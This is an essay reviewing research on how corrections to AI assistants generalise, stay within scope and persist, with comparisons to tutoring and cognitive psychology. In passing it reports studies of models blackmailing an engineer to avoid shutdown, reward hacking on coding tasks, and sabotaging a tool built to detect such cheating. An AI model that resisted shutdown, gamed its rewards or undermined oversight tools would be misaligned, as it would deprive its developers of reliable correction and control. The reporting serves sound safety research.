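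In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned a person's one-sentence correction into a small adjustment to a robot's movements. For a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, the correction was "forward a little, down a little", along with when to do it. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to all 50 attempts, it rescued 5 of the 9 that would have failed and spoiled 8 of the 41 that would have succeeded. The correction was right for the failures, but it had no condition limiting it to them.

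*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) stores each correction with a condition for when it applies. If a person corrects a robot for tilting a mug, one part of the stored correction detects when the robot is putting the mug down, and the other penalises tilting it. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots achieved 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the condition alone.

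Models can also keep following a correction that no longer applies. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding assistants followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices, unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix.

### One correction written in three ways

Suppose the developer whose assistant leaves debug files behind wants to store a correction. It could take any of these forms:

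- **Instance:** "Delete debug1.py, debug2.py and debug3.py."
- **Rule without limits:** "Clean up temporary files before finishing."
- **Scoped rule:** "Before finishing a task, delete the temporary files and scratch tables you created during it. Keep anything I asked for and anything that was there when you started. If I want to see your working files, leave them."

The table shows how each would turn out in six later tasks if the assistant followed the text exactly and treated any log or debugging output as temporary.

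| Later task | Instance | Rule without limits | Scoped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another repair produces debug files with new names | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A data analysis creates scratch tables in a database | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A test creates user accounts that nobody needs afterwards | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The developer asks for a log of the repair | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The folder holds another program's temporary files | Right | Wrong | Right |
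| The developer wants to look at the debug files | Right | Wrong | Right |

The instance gets the last three tasks right only because it has no effect on them. A developer who tested only those three would think it was as good as the scoped rule, and one who tested only new debug files would think the rule without limits was as good as the scoped rule.

The rule without limits relies on the assistant to work out the exceptions. A capable assistant would probably keep a log that the developer had just requested, but the models that Yoon and colleagues tested often didn't work out exceptions without a reminder. The scoped rule could miss test accounts, because they aren't among the kinds of clutter it lists. Adding the reason, "so that nobody has to clear up after you", might prompt the assistant to delete them too.

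Exceptions also make a rule harder to check. TellOnce uses simple programmatic checks only for rules that have no conditions or exceptions. It would have to use a language model to check the scoped rule, and the model's input would need to include what the developer had asked for and which files existed before the task began.

### Diagnosing the habit and deciding the scope

Writing the scoped rule involves diagnosis in the tutor's sense. Someone has to infer from three leftover files that the assistant habitually leaves its working materials behind, just as a tutor infers a subtraction bug from several wrong answers. TellOnce does part of this diagnosis by identifying which behaviour a complaint is about. It doesn't investigate why the assistant behaves that way, so it can't distinguish an assistant that lost track of its files from one that thought the developer wanted them. The people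 who wrote explanations for Avsian and colleagues came closer to a tutor's diagnosis, because they read the model's reasoning and had to say where it went wrong.

Deciding where the correction applies is a separate task with no close counterpart in correcting arithmetic. A student can apply a rule too widely, as the algebra students did when they subtracted a negative term from both sides, but where the rule holds is a mathematical fact that the tutor can look up. Whether an assistant should delete debug files in the developer's other projects depends on what the developer wants. Testing the assistant can't reveal that, and the developer's wishes may change over time.

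Such wishes are hard to guess even from a detailed record. Zhou and colleagues compared their method of simulating users with real corrections made by five AI researchers. The simulation detected 95% of the moments when a researcher had objected, but its corrections matched the preference behind the objection only 67% of the time. When TellOnce can't determine the scope of a comment from the developer's words and the rest of the session, it stores no lasting rule. An assistant could also ask, "Should I do this in every project, or only here?"

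## Whether training on corrections changes the general rule

A model that reads its corrections from a file has to recognise in every session that one of them applies. Training a correction into the weights removes that step, but usually also removes the words that state the correction's scope. If a developer trains the coding assistant on twenty sessions that all end with a clean folder, those sessions alone don't determine whether it learns to delete only its temporary files or everything it created.

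### Training on the revised answer

An early method turned comments into training examples by having a model act on them first. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote 20 revisions of each summary based on its comment, and they kept the revision closest in meaning to the comment. They then trained GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone. On 100 new posts, people preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used up to 5,000 comments and found that the summaries kept improving as the number grew.

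Since the test posts were new, GPT-3 had learned more than a list of revisions. But the judges only picked the summary they preferred, and nobody counted particular faults. So if someone commented that a summary left out the poster's question, we can't tell whether the trained model left out such questions less often.

### Moving the improvement to the first attempt

Most people want a good first answer, without having to comment on a bad one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that the obvious way of training with comments often fails to provide this. Let *x* be a question, *y*₀ the model's first answer, *y*₁ its revised answer after reading a comment, and *R* the reward for a correct answer. Ordinary training on such conversations maximises the average of

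*R*(*x*, *y*₀) + *R*(*x*, *y*₁),

whereas the developer wants to maximise the average of *R*(*x*, *y*₀), because no comment will be available later. A model can raise the first total a great deal by getting better at using comments, and hardly improve its first answers at all.

In their experiments, a large model commented on the answers of a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows accuracy on new problems. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and Shortest Path is a puzzle about crossing a grid.

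| | Knights and Knaves | Shortest Path | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before training | 5.8% | 3.4% | 37.6% |
| First attempt, trained without comments | 37.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| First attempt, trained on both attempts | 35.2% | 38.4% | 52.3% |
| Second attempt, after the same training | 63.6% | 83.6% | 69.2% |
| First attempt, trained by self-distillation | 80.2% | 83.0% | 54.8% |

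Training on both attempts improved the first one, but no more than training without comments did, except on a puzzle about distances in a grid of ones and zeros. On that puzzle, the first attempt reached 95.0% with comments and 12.5% without. So the benefit of comments can extend to the first attempt, but a developer can't count on it.

Self-distillation trains a model to keep the benefit of a comment when the comment is no longer there. The model answers a question, reads a comment on its answer and revises it. Training then makes the revised answer more likely in response to the original question alone. A tutor does something similar by asking a student to redo a corrected problem on a blank page.

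### Why good comments can stop the learning

The size of each training step depends on how much better a revision is than some baseline. The usual choice is the average reward of all the revisions of the same question. But if every revision is right, each one is exactly average, and the model learns nothing from that question. The same happens if every revision is wrong. With *N* revisions that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of a zero update is

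*p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Song and colleagues used groups of eight. If comments are good enough to make 95% of revisions correct, all eight would be correct for about two thirds of the questions (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66), and the model would learn nothing from those questions. Better comments would raise that share, so this method would waste more of their value.

Song and colleagues solve this by using the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. Suppose three of eight first attempts were right, an average of 0.375. A correct revision is then 0.625 above the baseline, and a wrong one is 0.375 below it. If all eight revisions are right, the model still learns from them unless the first attempts were all right too. On the two tasks where Song and colleagues compared the baselines, this one did better.

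They also had to accept a bias, because the model wrote its revisions with a comment in view. Strictly, they should have reweighted each revision by how likely the model was to write it without the comment. On one set of maths problems, a revision's probabilities with and without the comment typically differed by a factor of more than 10^61, because small differences multiply over thousands of words. Weights that vary so much make training unstable, and training worked better without them.

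### What the revised answers teach

The content of the comments mattered. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced them with a bare notice that the answer was correct or incorrect. This doesn't show that the model needed to be told what it got wrong, because nobody tested comments that explained the right method without mentioning the error.

Another of their methods keeps the ordinary training and also trains the model to predict the comments on its own answers. It did better than self-distillation on the puzzles and most of the maths, reaching 88.0% on first attempts at Knights and Knaves. This fits Klissarov and colleagues' finding that a model trained to predict a teacher's comments can learn to criticise its own work.

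The gains were much larger on problems similar to the practice ones. On new puzzles from the same generator as the training puzzles, self-distillation beat training without comments by more than 40 points. In competition maths, where the training and test problems came from different collections, the advantage was only two to four points. Self-distillation on stories also improved other kinds of writing, from 5.7 to 6.7 on a ten-point scale, while training without comments reached 5.9. None of these tests could show whether a model applied a lesson too broadly, because they contained no cases where a lesson should not apply.

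A correct revision doesn't always reflect better reasoning. In one Knights and Knaves example, the model had assumed without proof that a character was truthful, and the comment explained why this was circular. The revision gave the right role for all five characters but included no derivation, only a claim that one could find the answer by elimination. Training on that revision rewards skipping the derivation as well as giving the right answer. In a maths example, the comment corrected a faulty addition by stating the right sum, which was also the answer to the whole problem, so the model could copy it.

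### Marking an attempt word by word

A developer can use the comment to find the words in the original answer that need to change, instead of asking for a revision. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does this, called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In the paper's example, someone asks for a program that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n."

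1. The model writes its answer *y* to the question *x*.
2. The same model goes through that answer again with the feedback *f* in its input, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word.
3. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the new ones.

The loss adds up the differences at every position *t*:

Σ KL( π(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) ),

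where π gives the model's probabilities for the next word and KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.2, the signal there is ln(0.2/0.9), or about −1.5. Where the feedback makes no difference, the signal is zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead give every word in the answer the same credit or blame. The contrast resembles the one VanLehn found in tutoring programs, where feedback on steps helped students more than feedback on answers.

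On programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 27.9% to 48.8%. Reinforcement learning with rewards alone reached 41.2%, and training on successful revisions, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done, reached 42.7%. Average scores on unrelated tests fell slightly under all three methods, but least under SDPO.

However, these programming results provide little evidence about whether corrections change the model's general rule. The model appears to have trained on the same 131 problems used to measure its final accuracy, although the final check ran its programs on extra tests held back from training. Hübotter and colleagues did use separate test questions in science and tool use, where SDPO averaged 70.2% and the rewards-only method 66.6%. But the feedback in those experiments was a correct answer from another of the model's attempts, with no comment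 on the error.

SDPO also depends on the model's ability to understand feedback, since the model acts as its own tutor. Its advantage grew with model size, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with rewards alone. When the tutor's instructions included the original failed attempt, the model's new program produced the same output as the failed one 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the instructions left the attempt out. This looks like a milder form of the copying that Gumaan found in very small models.

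The method cannot represent how broadly a correction applies. "Don't include n" might be a fact about this one program or a standing preference about ranges, and the loss is the same either way.

### Facts that change without their consequences

Research on knowledge editing shows how narrow a change to the weights can be. An edit replaces one fact in a model without retraining the rest. Cohen and colleagues built a test called RippleEdits to find out whether the consequences of that fact change too. For example, if an edit makes Ben the brother of Ana, the model should also identify Ana as Ben's sister, as a person who learned the fact would.

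*SUIT* (2025) reports how three editing methods performed after 100 separate edits, each about a well-known subject. The examples in the table are invented to show the kinds of question asked.

| Question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact, with Ana under her pen name | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| A logical consequence: who is Ben's sister? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| A further fact about Ben: where does Ana's brother work? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
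| An indirect route to Ana: who is the brother of the author of her best-known novel? | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two newer methods always passed the test with a different name, so they had changed more than one sentence, but they got only about a quarter of the logical consequences right. The zeros are suspicious because three different methods produced them, and they may partly reflect the small number of questions or strict scoring. On questions about other facts, where the answers should have stayed the same, AlphaEdit scored 60% and SUIT 50%. A correction can therefore miss many of its logical consequences and also change facts it should leave alone.

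More recent results are broadly similar. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the test to two models that fill in missing words in any order, rather than writing from left to right as most language models do. An improved editing method made many more edits succeed, but left accuracy on logical consequences at 33% for one model and 50% for the other. Those figures come from only nine and eight edits, respectively. Some of the correct answers may not show understanding, because a model can answer some ripple questions by copying from the edited fact, as *PropMEND* (2025) points out.

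Putting the new fact in the prompt seems to work better than changing the model's weights. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, methods that changed the weights handled fewer than half of the ripple effects, and prompting did better. Lampinen and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They invented information that models couldn't have seen before, gave it to some models in the prompt and trained it into others, and asked questions that required different kinds of inference. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could generalise surprisingly narrowly, and in some cases models generalised better from the prompt.

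To fix this, they had the model draw inferences while the information was in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. A developer could do the same with a correction. With "delete your temporary files" in its prompt, the assistant could work out what this means for scratch tables and test accounts. The developer could then check those conclusions and train on the accepted ones along with the original sessions. The rejected conclusions would also be useful, since they show where the assistant would apply the correction too widely.

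### False arithmetic that carries over

Changing a rule through training can also affect problems quite different from the training examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, trained models on false arithmetic, such as "4 + 6 = 12". In one version, every sum was a few too high. The training data contained only bare calculations, but the tests were word problems, such as one about a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more. The models had to answer at once, so they couldn't write out the calculation and then complete it as they had in training.

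With about 3,000 examples, the models generally followed the false rule on word problems more than 80% of the time. To do so, they must have recognised that the story called for addition and then applied the false rule. The models differed more on harder rules. When "*a* + *b*" meant *a*² + *b*, an 8-billion-parameter model followed the false rule in 93% of bare calculations and 73% of word problems. A 3-billion-parameter model followed it in 78% of the calculations but only 16% of the word problems.

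One reason these changes spread, while edited facts often did not, is that the models saw thousands of examples of one rule, whereas an edit supplies a single fact. The models had probably also already learned to treat stories about cows as arithmetic problems, so a change in how they added could affect every story that called for addition.

When given false calculations as examples in the prompt, the models never applied the false rule to word problems. That seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues point out that a model might reasonably reject false arithmetic in a prompt. Invented information about unfamiliar things doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that training can change a rule, but also that it can make the rule worse and spread the error to new kinds of problem. It did not test whether the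 change would stay within any limits.

### Keeping a correction within its scope

A developer can build a correction's limits into the training data. Stephan and colleagues did this with C3PO, a method that starts from a single comment, such as a request for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions. GPT-4 writes questions the comment applies to and near-scope questions that only resemble them. Unrelated questions come from an existing collection. The model being corrected answers all the questions as it normally would, then revises its answers to the in-scope questions to follow the comment.

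Training combines these answers in one loss:

*L* = *L*(prefer the revision, in scope) + λ₁ *L*(keep the old answer, out of scope) + λ₂ *L*(keep the old answer, near scope).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the model's existing behaviour. The first term falls as the revision becomes more likely relative to the original answer. For one question it equals −ln σ(*r* − *o*), where *r* and *o* are the logarithms of the factors by which training has multiplied the probabilities of the revision and the original answer, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Before training, both factors are 1, so the term is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revision and halves that of the original answer, the difference is ln 4, σ gives 0.8, and the term falls to 0.22.

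Stephan and colleagues tested 100 comments on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They measured how much better the model followed each comment where it applied, and how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same.

| Method | Improvement in scope (higher is better) | Change elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
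| Training on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training only on the first term of the loss | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Without the protective terms (fourth row), the model preferred revisions over original answers in training, but it followed the comments less well and changed its behaviour elsewhere more than with any other method in the table. Adding the protective terms improved both scores. With C3PO, the model still followed comments somewhat less well than it did with the comment simply included in the prompt, so a developer who cares only about the cases the comment applies to would do better to leave it in the prompt.

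The main weakness is that GPT-4 decides what counts as near scope. It can probably tell that a question about Python's popularity doesn't call for code. But when the scope depends on what the developer wants, GPT-4 has to guess, and any wrong guesses go into the training data. GPT-4 also wrote the test questions, so its mistakes about scope could go unnoticed.

### Teaching a model one mistake

Training a model to make a particular mistake gives a cleaner test of scope than training it to follow a preference, because mathematics determines where the mistake can occur. Liu and colleagues first trained three small models to solve 16 types of linear equation, then trained each on a single mal-rule. The correct way to solve 4(3*x* + 2) = 20 is to multiply both terms in the brackets by 4, which gives *x* = 1. A student with one of the mal-rules multiplies only the 2, gets 3*x* + 8 = 20, and answers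 *x* = 4.

With enough examples, the models learned many of the mal-rules, but their accuracy also fell on types of equation where the mal-rule could not apply. They had learned a general tendency to make errors more than a specific mistake in, say, expanding brackets. Mixing in correct solutions largely fixed this. One correct example for every four wrong ones could be enough to restore accuracy on the other types of equation, and the models still made the intended mistake more than 90% of the time.

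When Liu and colleagues trained models on ten mal-rules together, the problem didn't arise. The models' accuracy at solving equations correctly rose from 93% to 98% as the number of examples grew. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of error helps a model distinguish wrong reasoning from right, even without extra correct examples. The requests may also have helped, because they specified whether to solve an equation correctly or reproduce a particular mistake, so the models could learn when each mistake applied. But learning the mistakes took a lot of data. With 80 examples of each mal-rule, the models learned only one of the ten reliably.

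All of this depended on training examples that showed the working. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the final wrong answers alone, the models produced the intended mistake less than 30% of the time, regardless of the number of examples, and less than 1% of the time for some mal-rules. Someone who sees only *x* = 4 can't tell which step went wrong, just as a tutor who sees only 25 can't tell which subtraction bug produced it. Chen and colleagues' models learned false arithmetic from answers alone, but each calculation had only one step, so the answer was enough to identify the rule.

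These results come from adding errors rather than correcting them, and a model may give up a faulty habit more or less easily than it acquires one. Still, the results suggest that sessions used to train the assistant to tidy up should show which files it created and when it deleted them, rather than only the final folder, and that some sessions should end with a log or another program's files still in place.

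### The reason a training example implies

Training on the same behaviour can have different effects depending on why the model seems to be doing it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by giving harmful advice. This broader misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

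A plausible explanation is that the models learned about the kind of assistant that would write each answer. Secretly giving someone dangerous code suggests ill will, which would also show in other conversations, whereas supplying it for a class suggests a willingness to help. Training on examples can therefore teach a model a broad rule that the examples don't state.

In inoculation prompting, developers who have to train on examples with an unwanted trait add an instruction that asks for the trait, then leave out the instruction when people use the model. The model can then learn to show the trait when asked, rather than in general. The same precaution makes sense for corrections. If a developer asked to see the debug files, a training example from that session should include the request. Otherwise the assistant may learn to leave debug files behind for everyone.

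### Training on stated reasons

Developers can also state the reason for a behaviour in the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this to stop Claude from taking seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In their first attempt, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

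They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. This brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. A different set, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, did equally well with about 1/28 as much text as the larger set. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour. That result matters more for fixing a rule, because the situations in the assessment were less like the training examples.

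Kutasov and colleagues expected, in words close to the tutors' advice, that training directly on the test dilemmas would "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". Their results support teaching reasons, but those reasons explained good conduct rather than what had gone wrong in an earlier answer. This is closer to reteaching with an explanation than to telling a student about a particular error. The results are also consistent with the experiments in which explanations of correct answers helped people with new questions.

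We also can't attribute all of the improvement to the reasons. As the final step in making the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the document that sets out its intended character. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

Anthropic's account of a related method, model spec midtraining, suggests that demonstrations alone can fall short because they don't specify which general principle the model should learn. The method therefore trains a model on documents that explain the principles before training it on examples of the behaviour. The developer with twenty clean folders has the same difficulty, since several rules fit all of them.

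### When a neutral sentence also helps

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of stated reasons on a very simple habit. They trained a small model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other topics, such as gift ideas. Some training examples opened with the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box", using the formatting command for a box. Others opened with a sentence unrelated to boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems."

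| Training examples | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.3% |
| Solutions with the neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Solutions with the sentence about boxing | 94.5% |

The neutral sentence produced about 62% of the improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, and other neutral sentences gave results as low as 21.5%. Without this comparison, they could easily have attributed the whole improvement to the content of the stated reason. Kutasov and colleagues' comparisons lack a similar control.

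The sentence about boxing isn't really a reason either, since it gives no purpose for the box, but the word "always" makes the scope explicit, which the maths solutions leave open. The model might also just be following the sentence after writing it. De la Fuente and Conmy therefore moved the sentence to different places in the responses, and the habit still carried over well. When they removed the boxed answers from what the model had to learn, it boxed 97.4% of answers outside maths.

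The goal in that experiment was for the model to put a box around every answer, so it couldn't test whether a stated reason also teaches a model when not to apply a behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy did test this, by training a model on everyday advice that took animal suffering into account. The model showed more concern for animals on new questions when the training responses explicitly gave animal welfare as the reason than when they made similar recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. It still gave normal answers about programming and factual science, where animals weren't relevant. It had learned when the concern applied, although the test questions where it applied were easy to tell apart from those where it didn't.

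The model that writes the reasons also affects the result. The smaller model picked up the new behaviour more strongly when GPT-4.1 rewrote the training responses than when it rewrote them itself, but it also lost more accuracy on difficult science questions. In a separate experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated requests from the start recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping the intended behaviour. A developer who uses a stronger model to write sessions about tidying up could add some of the assistant's own ordinary work to the training data, so that the assistant doesn't get worse at programming as it learns to tidy up.

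## Whether the old error is replaced or only suppressed

The last premise is that a correction lasts. A child who has stopped subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, regardless of which is on top, may have lost the habit or may only be suppressing it. Either way, the child passes today's test, but a child who is suppressing the habit is more likely to slip back into it in a hurried exam next month.

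### Childhood theories in educated adults

Young children often believe that the sun goes round the Earth, because it looks that way from the ground. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested whether such theories disappear when people learn better ones. They had adults judge statements true or false as fast as they could. "The moon revolves around the Earth" is true according to both the childhood theory and the scientific one. "The Earth revolves around the sun" describes the same kind of movement but is false according to the childhood theory. If that theory had disappeared, adults should find the second statement no harder to judge than the first.

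In the full study, published in 2012 and described in Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements from ten subjects, including astronomy, genetics and fractions. In all ten, students were slower and less accurate when a statement contradicted a childhood theory. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* reports Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

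Decades of knowing the correct science don't seem to remove the delay. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) compared 104 adults with an average age of 19.6 and 48 with an average age of 65.1. The older group was just as accurate, but the conflicting statements slowed them down more than the younger group. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young gave undergraduates a lesson that worked much like a refutation text. The students then judged more counterintuitive statements, such as "bubbles have weight", correctly, but no faster.

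However, a slow answer doesn't prove that someone still holds the old belief. When the word "red" is printed in green, people take longer to name the ink colour because they have to set aside the answer the word brings to mind, but they don't believe the ink is red. A childhood theory may likewise bring a competing answer to mind in adults who no longer believe it. Some of the delay could also come from familiarity, since people have more experience with the weight of bricks than with the weight of bubbles.

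Other evidence is harder to explain as a passing distraction. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) found that people with Alzheimer's disease were more willing than healthy people of their age to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. Young children also favour such explanations. Perhaps the disease removed later knowledge and exposed an idea that was still there. Or the patients may have formed the idea again, as VanLehn's students did when they repeatedly reached the same gap in their knowledge of subtraction and patched it. Similarly, someone who forgets that the Earth turns can easily conclude again that the sun moves around it, because the sun still appears to cross the sky.

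A timed test therefore shows only that something competes with the right answer. A tutor can find out whether a student would act on the old theory by asking for a prediction about an unfamiliar problem and allowing plenty of time. If the student predicts correctly, the old theory does little more than slow them down.

### Confident errors that return

A corrected error can also return over time. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested whether the tendency to correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones (hypercorrection) lasts. People answered science questions and saw the correct answers. Half answered the same questions again immediately, and the other half did so a week later.

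The effect appeared at both times, but after a week people had corrected fewer errors overall. When they didn't give the right answer, they sometimes repeated their original error, more often if they had been confident of it. The correction seems to have added a second answer without removing the first. People use the new answer while they remember it, but once they forget it, a well-established error is still available.

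*Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (Fazio, 2010) had reported the more encouraging result that confident errors people corrected after feedback stayed corrected a week later. Practice may explain the difference, since someone who has already given the right answer once after feedback has practised recalling it. Metcalfe and Miele (2014) found that an early test of this kind improved later performance and kept errors from returning. Butler recommends such practice to teachers in a Duke Today article (2012).

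This creates a small problem for measuring how long a correction lasts, because the early test also reinforces the correction. A tutor who tests every corrected item on Monday and again the following Monday will overestimate how well the correction alone would have held. Leaving half of the items out of the first test would avoid this.

### Retracted information that people keep using

People can accept and remember a correction and still reason from the original error, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers who could recall the retraction still blamed flammable materials when they had to explain features of the fire.

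The effect is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation kept a correlation of about 0.05 with people's responses after a correction, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. But a direct question may not reveal it. A reader who says there was no paint in the closet may still mention paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Editing a fact in a language model can fail in a similar way when the model states the new fact but not its consequences.

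Johnson and Seifert found that the retraction worked better when it came with another explanation for the fire, such as evidence of arson. Without one, readers who stopped blaming the paint had no explanation for the smoke. Similarly, a student whose tutor says only "don't take the smaller digit from the larger" still has to write an answer in the column but hasn't been told how to find it. Reteaching gives the student a way to do so. This may partly explain why adding a remark about the error made no difference in the Aberdeen studies, where both groups learned what to do instead.

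### Old abilities under a thin change

A correction that a model reads from a file doesn't change the model's weights, so the old error returns if someone deletes the correction. A developer can confirm this by running a few tasks without it. Training the model on the correction changes the weights, so it should do more to replace the error, but it may still only suppress it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly, such as counting how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They trained the models on a different task, such as counting another letter, until the old ability seemed to have gone. When they examined the models' internal activity, they found the old ability was usually intact. Training had typically added a small change, which they called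 a "wrapper", that affected whether the model used the ability. A few steps of further training on a related task restored the old ability.

Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same reasoning on himself in the 1880s. He relearned lists of syllables he could no longer recite and measured how much less time this took than learning them the first time. If a model needs 1,000 training steps to learn a habit and only 100 to relearn it after a correction, the saving is 90%, which suggests that most of the habit was still there. A second model that never had the habit should go through the same training for comparison, because 100 steps might be enough for any model that has already had extensive training.

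Training a model to imitate one that never had an ability isn't enough to remove that ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), models trained to imitate others that had never seen the unwanted material behaved like them but relearned the material quickly. When a new model, starting from random weights, was trained only on the corrected model's outputs, it learned the corrected behaviour, but much of the hidden ability did not transfer. Training a new model takes a lot of compute to address something as small as a complaint about debug files.

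Removing the assistant's ability to produce the old error may also be unnecessary. The developer will sometimes want it to leave a file in a folder, so the correction only has to change its tendency to leave files when nobody wants them. The ability can remain as long as later training doesn't revive that tendency. This is a real risk because developers train models repeatedly and for many purposes. The sensible precaution is to keep the tasks that first revealed the fault and rerun them after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to tidying up.

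### How deeply a model holds a trained-in belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied beliefs rather than abilities. They wanted to know whether a model that had learned an invented fact would treat it like the other things it knew, and they tested this in three ways:

- **Use:** whether the fact affects the model's answers to questions several steps removed from it, such as a rough estimate that depends on it.
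- **Challenge:** whether the model keeps to the fact when someone disputes it or asks the model to check its own beliefs.
- **Representation:** whether the model's internal activity for the fact looks like its activity for true statements.

Putting the fact in the prompt or editing it into the weights didn't produce deep belief by these measures. Training on a large collection of documents that treated the fact as true, such as invented news articles and textbooks, often did. The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, which the model abandoned more easily and represented differently from true facts. Shtulman and Valcarcel's students similarly had the most trouble with new knowledge that conflicted with older, better-connected knowledge.

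Models can also have inert knowledge, in that a belief they state when asked directly may have little effect on what they do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of documents to teach models about preferences in programming style. In early experiments, the models reliably stated what they had learned but often did not recall it while writing code.

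Højmark and colleagues made the beliefs easier to recall by dropping two features of the original method. Slocum and colleagues had included those features to stop models from mentioning the new fact in unrelated conversations. So training that helps a model recall a lesson when needed can also make it bring up the lesson in irrelevant contexts. Even with the changes, recall stayed low in some of the programming tasks.

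### Corrections that hold only in familiar settings

A correction may replace the old error only in the kind of situation where the model learned the correction. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes an example. The researchers gave a model information about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool 12% of the time.

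The model then went through ordinary safety training, based on people's ratings of conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to complete a job. Someone who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the correction had worked.

"Behave well" and "behave well in a chat" fit a set of chats equally well. Similarly, VanLehn's students who learned to borrow from the leftmost column had textbook examples that fit both that rule and the correct one. The students made an error that the lesson had never ruled out, rather than an old one that it had failed to remove.

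The setting also affects how people use what they know. In another experiment by Shtulman and Young, students saw pictures between the statements they were judging. Those whose pictures suggested a scientific view judged counterintuitive statements more accurately, but no faster, than those whose pictures suggested an everyday view. A physics teacher who tests students in the physics classroom gives them a hint about which theory to use.

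A developer can test whether the old error was replaced or only suppressed by keeping the decision the same and changing the context. For example, if the assistant promises in conversation to tell the developer when it can't finish a task, the developer can give it a task it can't finish that involves tools and files, without mentioning the promise.

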